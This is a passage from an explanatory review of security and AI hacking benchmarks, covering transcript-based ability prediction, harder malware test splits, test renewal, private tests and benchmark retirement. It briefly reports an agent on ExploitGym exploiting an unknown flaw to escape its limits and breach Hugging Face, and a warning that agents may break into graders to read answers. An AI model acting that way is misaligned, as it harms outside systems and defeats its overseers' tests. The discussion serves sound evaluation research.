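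2. Compute ℓ = ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)), which is zero if the judge preferred them equally often.
3. From pairs of reference models, whose abilities are known, estimate k, the amount by which ℓ rises for each unit of difference in ability.
4. Estimate m's ability as r's ability plus ℓ/k.
5. Average these estimates over all reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more dependable, and pull the result slightly towards the reference models' mean.

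For example, if the judge prefers the new model in 74 of 98 comparisons, ℓ is ln(75/25), or 1.10. With k = 1, the new model is 1.1 units more able than the reference model.

The researchers compared this with three other methods and a baseline. Since every model has the same score on tasks it has solved, the baseline gives each new model the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions:

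| Method | All four fields | Hacking only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Text statistics, such as length and number of tool calls | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error 5.3-fold overall, which is clear evidence that the transcripts contain information the scores lack. The practical gain is smaller, because the typical distance between prediction and truth shrank only 2.3-fold, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. By the study's estimates, the eight hacking agents of early 2026 were all within roughly one unit of each other, so a typical error of half a unit is too large to rank them reliably.

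The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than those of six months earlier. The early-2026 models were about 0.9 units better at hacking on average. A forecast that added the usual half-yearly progress would have been harder to beat.

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts and judged them again, using 40 tasks per field, to find which parts were informative. In hacking, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 without the model's reasoning and to 0.79 without its tool calls and their output. Removing the ordinary messages made no significant difference. The last third of a hacking transcript mattered most and was the only third that beat the baseline by itself. In coding, tool use also makes up about half of each transcript, but removing it had no effect.

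Reasoning's role matters because the companies behind the strongest models usually hide their models' reasoning. Even without access to it, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the researchers tested those models only on coding, so it is still unknown how well the method works for closed models in hacking.

The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. The first widely available reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than earlier models. The judges had been calibrated on models from late 2024, and they underestimated the five reasoning models in the test by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges only reduced it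 to 3.37. The hacking tests go back only to late 2025, so their good results come from a period without such a jump. A method like this is therefore least dependable during a sudden jump in ability, which is when evaluators most need a warning.

The study's definition of saturation also favors pairwise judging. Weaker models can still fail a task that the three strongest reference models solve, and good and poor solutions may look most different on such tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error across the four fields, and from 19% to 40% in hacking. The higher figures are a better guide to a benchmark that is saturated for every model.

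It is also unclear what the judges reward. In the study's worked example, a science question, the judge twice preferred GLM-5.2's solution to a weaker model's because its derivation was more rigorous, but missed a mistake in that derivation. The judge still picked the more able model, but a developer could probably train a model to produce impressive-looking derivations without making it any better. That would matter little in a one-off study, but a good deal if companies began to report such ratings.

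*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to re-rank eight near-tied models on each of four general benchmarks. A language model compares their existing answers in a knockout tournament, using a checklist that gets more detailed in later rounds. The rankings agreed closely with those from comparing every pair, with correlations of 0.83 to 1.00, and took about 12 calls per task instead of 28. However, both procedures rely on a language model's judgment, and Chen and colleagues warn that a wider spread of scores does not make a ranking valid. The October study provides stronger evidence because it checked its predictions against harder tasks, though this means its method still depends on someone having built such tasks for the reference models.

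## Can a benchmark be made harder on purpose?

Researchers can make a harder test from existing data by keeping mainly the difficult items, as Tavallaee and colleagues did for NSL-KDD, or by changing how the items are split between training and test. Malware researchers have since tried both.

### Splits with a chosen difficulty

University researchers usually work with tens of thousands of programs, and antivirus companies with tens of millions. Patel and colleagues put the price of a VirusTotal licence, which many datasets require for access to the original files, at $400,000 a year. Instead of collecting more files, they tried to learn more from a small test by lowering the scores on it. Their method uses malware families, because a detector that has learned one family may recognise a second and miss a third:

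1. They took 184 common families from VirusShare, a free malware collection, with 8,000 training files and 2,000 test files each. The harmless files came from EMBER2018.
2. They trained the neural network MalConv on one family at a time, together with 8,000 harmless files, and measured its recall on all 184 families. This gave a table of 184 rows (the family used for training) by 184 columns (the family used for testing).
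3. They chose a target recall of 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one or 0.25 for a hard one, and listed every cell of the table within 0.05 of the target.
4. They drew cells from the list at random. A cell's two families joined the training side and the test side only if every training family chosen so far had a recall near the target on every test family.
5. They stopped at ten families on each side. If the search got stuck, they widened the tolerance by 0.05 and went on.

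Patel and colleagues made ten splits for each level of difficulty. Each split has 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files, and no family appears in both.

Simpler ways of choosing training families did not work. Training MalConv on the five families that generalised best gave an average recall of about 70%, but recall varied enormously between test families. With more families, up to 35, the average fluctuated between 71% and 81%. Trained on the ten families that generalised worst, the network caught nearly all the malware in those ten and almost none in the other 174, because it had memorised ten very distinctive families. The search therefore looks for families between these two extremes, which can help to rank detectors.

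The splits lowered the scores of all four detectors:

| Detector | Usual split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with EMBER's features | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Counts of short byte sequences | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but at least those for the hard split are probably recall. The file counts imply that half of each test set is harmless, so a program that flags nothing would be 50% accurate. For MalConvGCT's accuracy to be only 33.49%, it would have to flag at least 33% of the harmless files, even if it caught no malware. The paper's chart of MalConvGCT's training also plots recall. The figures for the usual split may be recall too, since the table doesn't indicate a different metric for them.

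The paper gives no false positive rates for the table's results. Catching 72.80% of unfamiliar malware would be a good result with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, but a poor one with one in ten. Some of the gaps between detectors may also come from how readily each one flags a file.

Still, the hard splits leave XGBoost room to improve, which makes improvements much easier to measure. If a new version of XGBoost missed a tenth fewer malicious files, its score would rise from 99.64% to 99.68% on the usual split and from 72.8% to 75.5% on the hard one, assuming the figures are recall. By Miller's formula, a reliable unpaired comparison would take about 412,000 malicious files on the usual split and about 4,100 on the hard one.

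The hundredfold saving is smaller than it appears, because the 20,000 malicious test files in a split come from only ten families and are far from independent. Patel and colleagues made ten splits per level so that researchers can check whether a gain holds up across them. But ten splits of 20 families would need 200 families to avoid overlap, and there are only 184, so some must recur. Patel and colleagues argue that the overlap does no harm because researchers train on each split separately. That keeps test families out of the training data, but two splits that share test families still don't provide fully independent evidence.

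### Does a gain on a hard split mean anything?

MalConvGCT beats the older MalConv by about two points on the usual split. It does worse than MalConv on the easy, medium and hard splits, and trails by 11 points on the hard one. Patel and colleagues do not test which detector would do better on a company's computers. They show that the splits are harder, and that one way of building them gives consistent difficulty, but not that a detector that does better on them would also do better in use. To test that, someone would have to rank several detectors on the hard splits and compare the ranking with their results on malware from later months.

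The rankings may not agree. A detector in a real product learns from thousands of families, and a new family may resemble one of them, while a detector trained on one of these splits learns from only ten. The splits therefore measure how well a detector generalises from very little variety, which may be a different skill from the one a product needs.

Using MalConv to define difficulty may also have affected the ranking. The easy splits consist of families on which MalConv did well, and the hard splits of families on which it did badly. The byte-sequence method is 6 points behind MalConv on the easy splits, 2 points ahead on the medium ones and 14 points ahead on the hard ones. If the splits were neutral, there would be no obvious reason for MalConv to fall behind so steadily. Patel and colleagues reply that XGBoost, which uses very different features, also does worse on the hard splits,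 and that a table built with XGBoost looks nearly identical. This is good evidence that part of the difficulty lies in the malware itself, but it doesn't show that the comparison is fair to MalConv or closely related models.

### Malware that antivirus products missed

EMBER2024 includes a deliberately difficult challenge set of 6,315 files that no antivirus product flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged when they rescanned them 30 days or more after upload. Joyce and colleagues found these files by fetching VirusTotal's verdicts on each new file within a day of its first upload and again at least 90 days later. They kept the files out of the ordinary training and test sets, and also excluded near-duplicates from the same week.

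The baseline's PR AUC drops from 0.9971 to 0.5722 on this set because the malware is harder to detect and makes up a much smaller share of the files. The smaller share alone can have a large effect. At a 1% false positive rate, the baseline's precision on the ordinary test is 99%, but it would be 66% if that test had 6,315 equally easy malicious files instead of 303,000.

Joyce and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also scoring the baseline on 6,315 ordinary malicious files picked at random, but they do not report such a test. Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan something close to it in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*. Their evaluation on EMBER2024's Windows files will repeat its measurements with about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones, which is almost exactly the ratio in the Windows part of the challenge set. They leave out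 the challenge set and have published no results yet, but their figures for ordinary malware would supply the missing comparison.

Until then, the smaller fall in ROC AUC, from 0.9969 to 0.9542, is the safer guide to how much harder the malware is. PR AUC is still useful for comparing two detectors on the same files. The following table does this for each file format in the challenge set. The general model learned from all formats and the specialist only from the one in question:

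| Format | Challenge files | Malware's share of the test | ROC AUC, general | ROC AUC, specialist | PR AUC, general | PR AUC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 814 | 1.3% | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.321 | 0.465 |
| Windows, .NET | 805 | 2.6% | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.794 | 0.854 |
| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.870 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.237 |
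| Linux | 386 | 11.4% | 0.898 | 0.931 | 0.520 | 0.601 |
| PDF | 805 | 11.8% | 0.780 | 0.907 | 0.615 | 0.784 |

64-bit Windows malware is the hardest to detect by the general model's PR AUC, with PDF malware much easier, but PDF malware is the hardest by a wide margin when measured by ROC AUC. The PDF test has nine times the share of malware, which probably explains most of the disagreement, so comparing PR AUC across rows is misleading.

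Comparing the two models within a row is fair, and there the challenge set separates them as its makers intended. On ordinary 64-bit Windows files, their PR AUCs are nearly identical, at 0.9985 and 0.9990. On the challenge files, the gap is 0.14. Specialists also have a higher ROC AUC than the general model in every format on both the ordinary and challenge tests, so making the test harder did not reverse the ranking.

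The Android results show why one metric is not enough. The specialist has the better ROC AUC there but a far worse PR AUC, 0.237 against 0.764. This can happen if it ranks most pairs of malicious and harmless apps correctly but gives its highest scores to a few hundred harmless ones. With only 256 malicious apps, that is enough to lower PR AUC sharply.

To find enough evasive files, Joyce and colleagues collected them from all 64 weeks of the dataset, including the 52 weeks that supplied the training data, so the challenge set is not a test on future malware. Raff and Kapoor (2026) found in *Trouble With Time* that only 605 of the set's 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period. For the other 4,263, a detector may have trained on later relatives of the file it is tested on. This date leakage probably makes the baseline's scores on the challenge set overestimate how well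 it would detect new evasive malware.

Researchers who want to avoid it can use only the 605 newer files, but that leaves a small test. If two detectors each catch about half of the malware, the smallest gap between them that can be reliably detected, by Miller's formula, is about 2.5 percentage points with all 6,315 files and about 8 with 605. Comparing the detectors' results file by file would reduce both figures, and similar files within the set would increase them.

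Other researchers seem to have rarely used the challenge set to compare detectors. Raff and Kapoor used it for a different task, predicting when a file first appeared and whether the compile date in its header is plausible. One of their classifiers looked for plainly false dates, such as dates in the future. Its ROC AUC was 0.997 on the challenge files and 0.992 on the malware in the ordinary test, so files that are hard to recognise as malware are evidently not hard to classify in every task.

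### Unseen families

A milder way to make the test harder is to keep only malware from families missing from the training data, as EMBER2024's unseen-family test does. The baseline's PR AUC on that test is 0.8992. This score and the baseline's score on the challenge set are low partly because malware is so rare in both tests.

The test may also leave out the newest malware. Joyce and colleagues included only families with at least ten files in the test set, and about 16% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets have no family label. Files that antivirus products cannot name are probably more likely than most to be new malware. Patel and colleagues' splits have the same limitation, because they need about 10,000 labelled files per family.

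Catch rates would give a clearer picture than PR AUC because they do not depend on how rare malware is. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports them for BODMAS, the collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. A LightGBM model trained on three months of data and tested on the next eleven caught between 97% and 99% of the malware from families it had seen and between 70% and 96% of the malware from new ones, depending on the month. New families grew from 1.3% of a month's malware to 18%. The overall score can therefore stay high for months while a growing share of the malware comes from families the model catches less often.

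### Mislabelled and unusual items

Selecting hard items also selects labelling mistakes. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 10,000 labels are wrong, and that a detector judges 99% of all items correctly. It will misjudge about 99 correctly labelled items, and it will also appear to misjudge about 99 of the mislabelled ones, because its correct answers contradict their labels. If researchers build a hard set from these apparent errors, half of the set will be mislabelled, and a perfect detector would score 50% on it.

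The challenge set avoids the worst of this, because Joyce and colleagues did not select files that their own baseline got wrong. *MalDICT* (Joyce, Raff and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier dataset, also found that five independent antivirus products very rarely agree on a false alarm. But most new files that no product flags are harmless, so even rare mistakes could add up. EMBER2024 has about 1.6 million harmless files. If five products had wrongly come to flag one such file in 1,000, the challenge set would contain about 1,600 harmless files, a quarter of its total. At one in 10,000, the share would be 2.5%. Nobody has published the real rate. Independence is also hard to establish, because antivirus products license each other's engines and copy each other's verdicts. *MalDICT* lists eleven that use the BitDefender engine to some degree, and says that some other links between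 products are poorly understood.

EMBER2024's challenge set, however, excludes the hardest malware, because a file enters only if antivirus products eventually detect it. Malware they keep missing would count as harmless. Labels from other sources can avoid this problem. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its Android malware from experts' technical reports and measures a file's difficulty by how many antivirus products flag it. Every sample of the Cookiethief family is flagged by more than 42 products, while some samples of the Gigabud family are flagged by none.

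A hard set also does not represent the mix of files a detector encounters in use. Suppose that evasive files are 1% of the malware a company encounters. A new detector catches 60% of them instead of 50%, but its detection rate on the other 99% falls by 0.2 percentage points. The gain adds 0.1 points to its overall detection rate and the loss subtracts about 0.2, so it catches less malware in total. A company might still prefer it if other checks already stop most ordinary malware. A score on the hard set alone is therefore not enough to choose between the detectors, because the better choice depends on the company's other checks.

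EMBER2024's design is better than NSL-KDD's because Joyce and colleagues left the ordinary test unchanged and published the hard files as a separate set. Researchers can therefore report both scores and weight each to suit their purpose. NSL-KDD mixes easy and hard records in proportions that match no real network.

### Stricter scoring of the same data

Researchers can also make a benchmark harder without changing its data by scoring detectors at a very low false positive rate. The best detector that Vieira and colleagues trained had a ROC AUC of 0.998 but missed nearly 9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

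As with SOREL-20M, the size of the test set limits how low a false-alarm rate can be measured reliably. On EMBER2024's 303,000 harmless test files, a rate of 0.01% means only 30 false alarms, and that count has a typical error of 18%. The Linux part of the test set has 3,000 harmless files, so even at a rate of 0.1%, the result depends on the three highest-scoring ones.

Wrong labels also limit how hard a benchmark can be made. If one in 1,000 files labeled harmless is malware that every antivirus product missed, a perfect detector would flag it and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the strictest thresholds, correct detections may therefore lower a detector's score.

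The false alarm rate researchers choose can also differ from the rate users get. EMBER2024's figure of 94.48% at 1% false alarms uses a threshold set on the test files themselves, so the false alarm rate is exactly 1% by construction. A user has to set the threshold beforehand. The LightGBM model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* never fell below a ROC AUC of 0.9986 in eleven months, but a threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. On a million harmless files, 0.62% is 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) uses a more realistic procedure, setting the threshold on separate validation files and reporting the resulting false positive rate on the test files. This needs no new data and would show a kind of failure that the usual scores miss.

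Strict scoring does not make a benchmark harder when its items are too easy. On the 184,103 Windows files in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even counts of each byte value reached a ROC AUC of 0.990. The test became harder when the training data left out all harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft tools. MalConv then gave 18% of those programs a score above 0.999. A threshold that limited false positives to 1% was higher than every malicious file's score, so MalConv caught no malware. LightGBM, using features of the file's structure, still caught 99.2%.

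That change used unfamiliar harmless files to reveal a difference between two detectors that had both looked nearly perfect. Patel and colleagues' splits and EMBER2024's challenge set make only the malware harder. Unfamiliar software may be at least as important a test for a detector that has to scan millions of harmless programs.

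## Does renewing or hiding a test keep it informative?

A test made only of hard items is still a fixed test. Once researchers publish it, developers can tune their systems to it, language models can pick up its answers from the web, and its attacks become outdated. To prevent this, test makers can replace the items regularly or keep them secret.

### Sixty language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. They calculated their saturation index for 60 text benchmarks for language models, and 29 had high or very high saturation. Of the features they compared (age, size, secrecy and design), only age and size were consistently linked to saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. The four private benchmarks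 were no less saturated than the 56 public ones, so Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

There is very little evidence on whether keeping a benchmark private slows saturation. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but their data could not have confirmed it.

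The age trend is also weak and, by itself, not statistically significant. If each of the three age groups had 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-point gap would amount to two or three benchmarks, which is less than one standard error. The trend may be stronger than it looks, though, because Akhtar and colleagues kept only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards. That rule may have excluded old benchmarks that developers dropped after they became saturated.

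The link with size is partly built into the index, which treats a given gap as more meaningful on a larger test. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The index then depends only on the number of items:

| Test items | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | High |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | Low |

A larger test does separate close competitors better, so the finding is not wrong, but it doesn't show that large tests stay hard for longer. To test that, researchers would have to compare test size with the raw gap between the leading models.

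Little of this applies directly to security, because none of the 60 benchmarks covers malware, intrusions or hacking. Malware datasets were nearly saturated on release, so age cannot explain their saturation, and SOREL-20M's large size did not prevent it. The results probably apply better to tests of hacking agents, because the agents are built on the same language models and the tests often start out hard.

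Akhtar and colleagues also found that adding new questions does not guarantee that a test stays informative. LiveBench is stagnant even though it regularly gets new questions, and LiveCodeBench, which also gets them, has a saturation index of 0.77. Each test has about 1,000 questions, which is too few to measure small gaps between models.

### Why security tests go out of date

A grammar question from 2018 is still usable, but a software flaw from that year probably has a patch, a public description and perhaps a published attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using early intrusion datasets for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years of release.

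Newer collections show how quickly software flaws change. *X.js* (2026) covers flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. It found that these flaws have changed considerably since 2022, when the most widely used datasets end. *CVE-Factory* (2026) reports that attacks on AI tools such as LangChain often appear in the public catalogue of software flaws but not in existing benchmarks.

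The evidence that AI models do worse on new flaws is less clear. In the tests reported in *CVE-Factory*, all models did worse on flaws disclosed after their release than on older ones, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one particular agent program. The models may have read about the older flaws in training, which would be contamination, or the flaws themselves may have changed. *CVE-Factory* concludes that both contributed to the drop, but the comparison cannot show how much each did.

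*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) found no clear drop in models' success at finding flaws fixed after their training data ended. Models search the core of Windows for flaws, and the researchers check the results against Microsoft's security updates. Of 228 fixes, 171 came out between July and September, after the training cutoff of every model that has a published one. For those four models, the odds of finding a flaw fixed after the cutoff were 0.92 times the odds for one fixed before it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.83, so the odds could be about half as high or nearly twice as high.

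### Price baskets, contests and live targets

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index. Statistical offices measure inflation with a basket of goods and change the basket as people's spending changes. Test makers would choose a representative set of tasks and change it as companies patch their machines and attackers find new methods. To choose those tasks, they would need data on the attacks that companies face, which is much harder to get than the survey data from households that statisticians can use to choose the basket.

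They also take fuzzing competitions as a model. Fuzzing programs feed malformed inputs to software until it crashes, and the organisers set new challenges every few months. *CTFusion* (2026) similarly enters hacking agents in live capture-the-flag contests, where the tasks are too new for any model to have seen the solutions. Its analysis suggests that contamination may have affected results on older tasks.

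New contests can still be too easy. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their agent won several hacking contests in 2025. In one contest with 163 teams, it captured 19 of 20 flags. They say contests made up of separate puzzles are a solved game for well-engineered agents, and they want organisers to switch to contests in which teams attack each other's systems and defend their own. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent, so they have an interest in the claim. But if an agent captures 19 of 20 flags, the contest can barely distinguish it from a better agent, however new the tasks are.

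Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider testing agents on real systems in use. Bug bounty platforms already do this with people, as companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their running software. Such a test would always be current. But an agent could damage a live system, and no one could repeat the test after the owner fixed the flaw.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' last proposal is to have AI agents write the tasks. Some agents would find and repair flaws in the latest code, and those flaws would become tasks for other agents. As the agents improved, the tasks would get harder without experts having to write each one. But if the agent that sets the tasks overlooks a type of flaw, the test will contain none, and an agent that also overlooks it could get a perfect score. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using a mix of models, training data and tools to write the tasks, but they do not expect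 this to remove the bias completely.

### New malware files and newly disclosed flaws

Joyce and colleagues expected EMBER2024 to become outdated, so they published the programs used to build it. The programs fetch VirusTotal's verdicts on a collection of files, label the files, leave out near-duplicates and download a set number of the rest. Anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal can build a newer dataset with the same method, but that access is expensive.

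Reliable labels for a new dataset also take time. With the 90-day wait that Joyce and colleagues used, the dataset will always be about three months behind current malware. Publishing it sooner would leave more of the newest evasive malware mislabeled as harmless.

Renewing the EMBER test also did little to make it harder, since the baselines for the 2017 and 2024 versions both score close to the maximum. The new files are useful for testing whether a detector works on recent malware, but most are as easy to classify as the old ones.

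Newly disclosed software flaws are a better source of hard tasks. *CVE-Factory* presents LiveCVEBench, which has 190 tasks from 153 software projects and grows as new flaws become public. Its task descriptions imitate a user's bug report instead of a technical notice, so the agent has to work out the cause from vague symptoms. *X.js* builds its tasks from newly published notices in GitHub's database of security flaws. Renewing a test this way can restore much of its room to measure improvement. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39% on recent flaws.

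### Private tests

BB Arena keeps its tasks secret. It has 100 websites and web services with deliberate flaws, based on its makers' own security research, and AI agents attack them without seeing the source code. A task counts as solved only if the agent proves all four successive stages of an attack. In the results of 25 November 2026, published as BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks, with 22, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each.

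BB Arena says that models cannot have trained on these tasks. Outsiders cannot check this claim or whether all 100 tasks are solvable. BB Arena also sells practice targets for training AI models, so it benefits if its test makes current models look weak. If developers buy these targets, their models may learn the style of the hidden test without seeing any of its tasks.

The score of 22 probably understates what the best AI models can do. Eleven of the 31 tested configurations (a model at a set effort level) have no rank because they refused too many tasks on safety grounds. The ranked list also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that broke into AISI's hardest cyber range.

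A test with a low top score may still fail to separate the leading models. On BB Arena, the first three models are one task apart, and the fifth solved 12 tasks. The best model failed 78% of the tasks, yet Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these scores is 0.697, just under their threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. BB Arena would need more tasks to rank the leaders reliably.

Secrecy is also harder to keep when the test-taker is a hacking agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that an agent may find it easier to break into the testing system and read the answers than to solve the task. They suggest first paying for a trial attack, and considering the test reasonably secure if an agent told to cheat cannot do so on a budget of, say, $10,000. But keeping the answers secret does not stop an agent from solving the tasks honestly. AISI's Zero Energy was new when the GPT-6 models first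 attempted it, and they solved it in every finished run.

### MITRE's yearly test

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has tested products that watch computers for attacks every year since 2019. Its staff imitate the methods of real hacking groups on a test network and record which steps each product detects. They choose different groups each year. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) gives these results for four rounds:

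| Year | Companies taking part | Share of attack steps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Under 50% for two-thirds of the companies |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

In 2022 and 2023, scores on MITRE's test left room for improvement. In 2024 MITRE added background noise and cloud systems to make the test more realistic. Some companies responded by setting their products to raise alerts for all kinds of noise, producing more alerts than any customer could tolerate. In 2025 the average score was close to the maximum.

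Techzine says the weaker companies had dropped out by 2025, and it takes the high scores as a sign that the test is outdated. But MITRE had tried to make the test harder. Charles Clancy, its chief technology officer, conceded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that the balance between difficulty and what companies could manage had not been right. Some strong companies also left, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which had detected 108 of 109 steps in 2022. All three said they wanted to put their resources into their products. Because the group of companies changed so much, the average score is very weak evidence of whether products improved.

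Companies also know in advance which hacking groups MITRE will imitate, and they can adjust their products during the test. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that a company claiming 100% is probably showing only the results that suit it, using unrealistic settings, or treating the test as a competition. MITRE does not rank the products.

### Fresh threats, familiar scores

AV-Comparatives, a lab that tests antivirus products, replaces its test items much more often. According to its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), it checks tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year and discards many because they duplicate others, disappear during the test or cannot infect a fully updated computer. About 200 were left for February and March.

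Scores are near the ceiling anyway. J-Stories' *independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that three business products tied for first place at 99.8% in a test of 400 cases from March to June, which means each missed one case. In the lab's test of 20 products for home users, seven received the highest award, according to AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

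These products are probably good at stopping common threats, which may be what a customer wants to know. The lab warns that a score of 100% covers only the widespread threats in the test. A test that samples what ordinary users meet will consist mostly of easy cases, however often the lab replaces them. MITRE deliberately picks advanced attackers, which makes its test harder but less typical of everyday use.

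### What renewal costs

If the average score rises from 70% to 80% between two rounds with different attacks, either the products got better or the attacks got easier. Clancy says that MITRE's rounds differ too much to serve as a benchmark over time. Statistical offices face the same problem when they change the basket of goods, and can solve it by pricing both baskets for the same month. Test makers can similarly run several systems on both the old and new tasks. The two ExploitBench results for GPT-6 Astra are a small example. If a later model scores 60% on the recent flaws, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting them, a difference the saturated original could not measure.

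Renewal is also slow and expensive. AISI spent months building Zero Energy, and an agent beat it within hours. Researchers worked on ExploitGym for about three months before publishing it in May 2026, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about two-thirds of the benchmark's estimated ceiling. MITRE has 12 to 15 people working on its evaluations, and participating companies need staff for them too. Collecting new flaws automatically, as in *X.js*, should make each task cheaper but gives test makers less control over the tasks' difficulty.

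Tests of hacking agents can also harm outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with their safeguards off and only limited internet access. Decipher reports that an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past those limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing agents on live systems would be even riskier, since ExploitGym uses copies of known flaws in a closed environment.

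### A stable core with fresh tasks

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which test makers keep a fixed set of tasks for comparisons over time and add a changing set drawn from recent flaws and current hacking contests. The fixed set will eventually saturate, but it can still show when a new version of a system has become worse.

The two sets together can also help to measure contamination, if the test makers keep an old model for comparison. Suppose the scores are:

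| Model | Core tasks | Fresh tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained before anyone published either set | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| New model, trained after the core became public | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The old model cannot have memorised either set, so its 10-point difference shows how much harder the fresh tasks are. The new model's difference is 20 points larger, and those 20 points are a rough estimate of how much it gained from seeing the core tasks or their solutions in training. They are only a rough estimate because a point near the maximum score is not equivalent to a point in the middle of the scale, and because the new model may have improved more on some kinds of task than on others. This method also requires the old model to remain available, and companies often withdraw old models.

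The fresh set also has to be large enough to give a precise score. If a test maker adds 50 new tasks a month, a score of 60% on one month's tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. Pooling six months of tasks lowers that to about 3 points, but the oldest tasks are then half a year old and may be in the newest models' training data.

### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark. Their examples come mostly from general language tests, but most of the reasons also apply to security:

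| Reason | Example from security |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Cybench, for the strongest models |
| Contamination | Hacking tasks with published solutions |
| Unbalanced classes | KDD Cup 99, where floods make up most of the data |
| Many wrong labels | BigVul |
| The task no longer matters | Detecting floods that hardly affect a properly configured server |
| Assumptions that no longer hold | Treating sandbox recordings as a substitute for users' machines |
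| Labels that change their meaning | No clear case |

The paper distinguishes full retirement from partial retirement, in which the maintainers repair a benchmark or remove its bad parts. Correcting CIC-IDS2017 came close to partial retirement, although the original remains in use. San Joaquin and colleagues want every benchmark to have a version number, a contact person and a retirement plan from the start. They also want maintainers who retire a benchmark to publish their reasons, name a replacement if one exists and explain how to read past results.

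Maintainers may not want to do this. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies like to keep benchmarks on which their products look good, that researchers want to protect their earlier work, and that some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer. They therefore propose that governments or industry bodies also publish lists of retired benchmarks, with a right of appeal. Fraunhofer FKIE already does a little of this by advising against using NSL-KDD without reservations, but it cannot stop anyone from using the dataset.

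San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that test makers revise, expand or retire a benchmark once the leading systems become statistically indistinguishable. As a rule for retirement alone, this would be too strict, because it could remove BB Arena, where the top three models are one task apart but agents still fail most tasks. Adding tasks would be better there. A sensible retirement rule would also require the top scores to be near the highest score the test allows.

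A benchmark may remain useful to some users after it stops being useful to others. Cybench no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, but weaker ones still score far below its maximum. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate retirement lists for different uses, which would let a small laboratory keep using Cybench after the largest laboratories have stopped.
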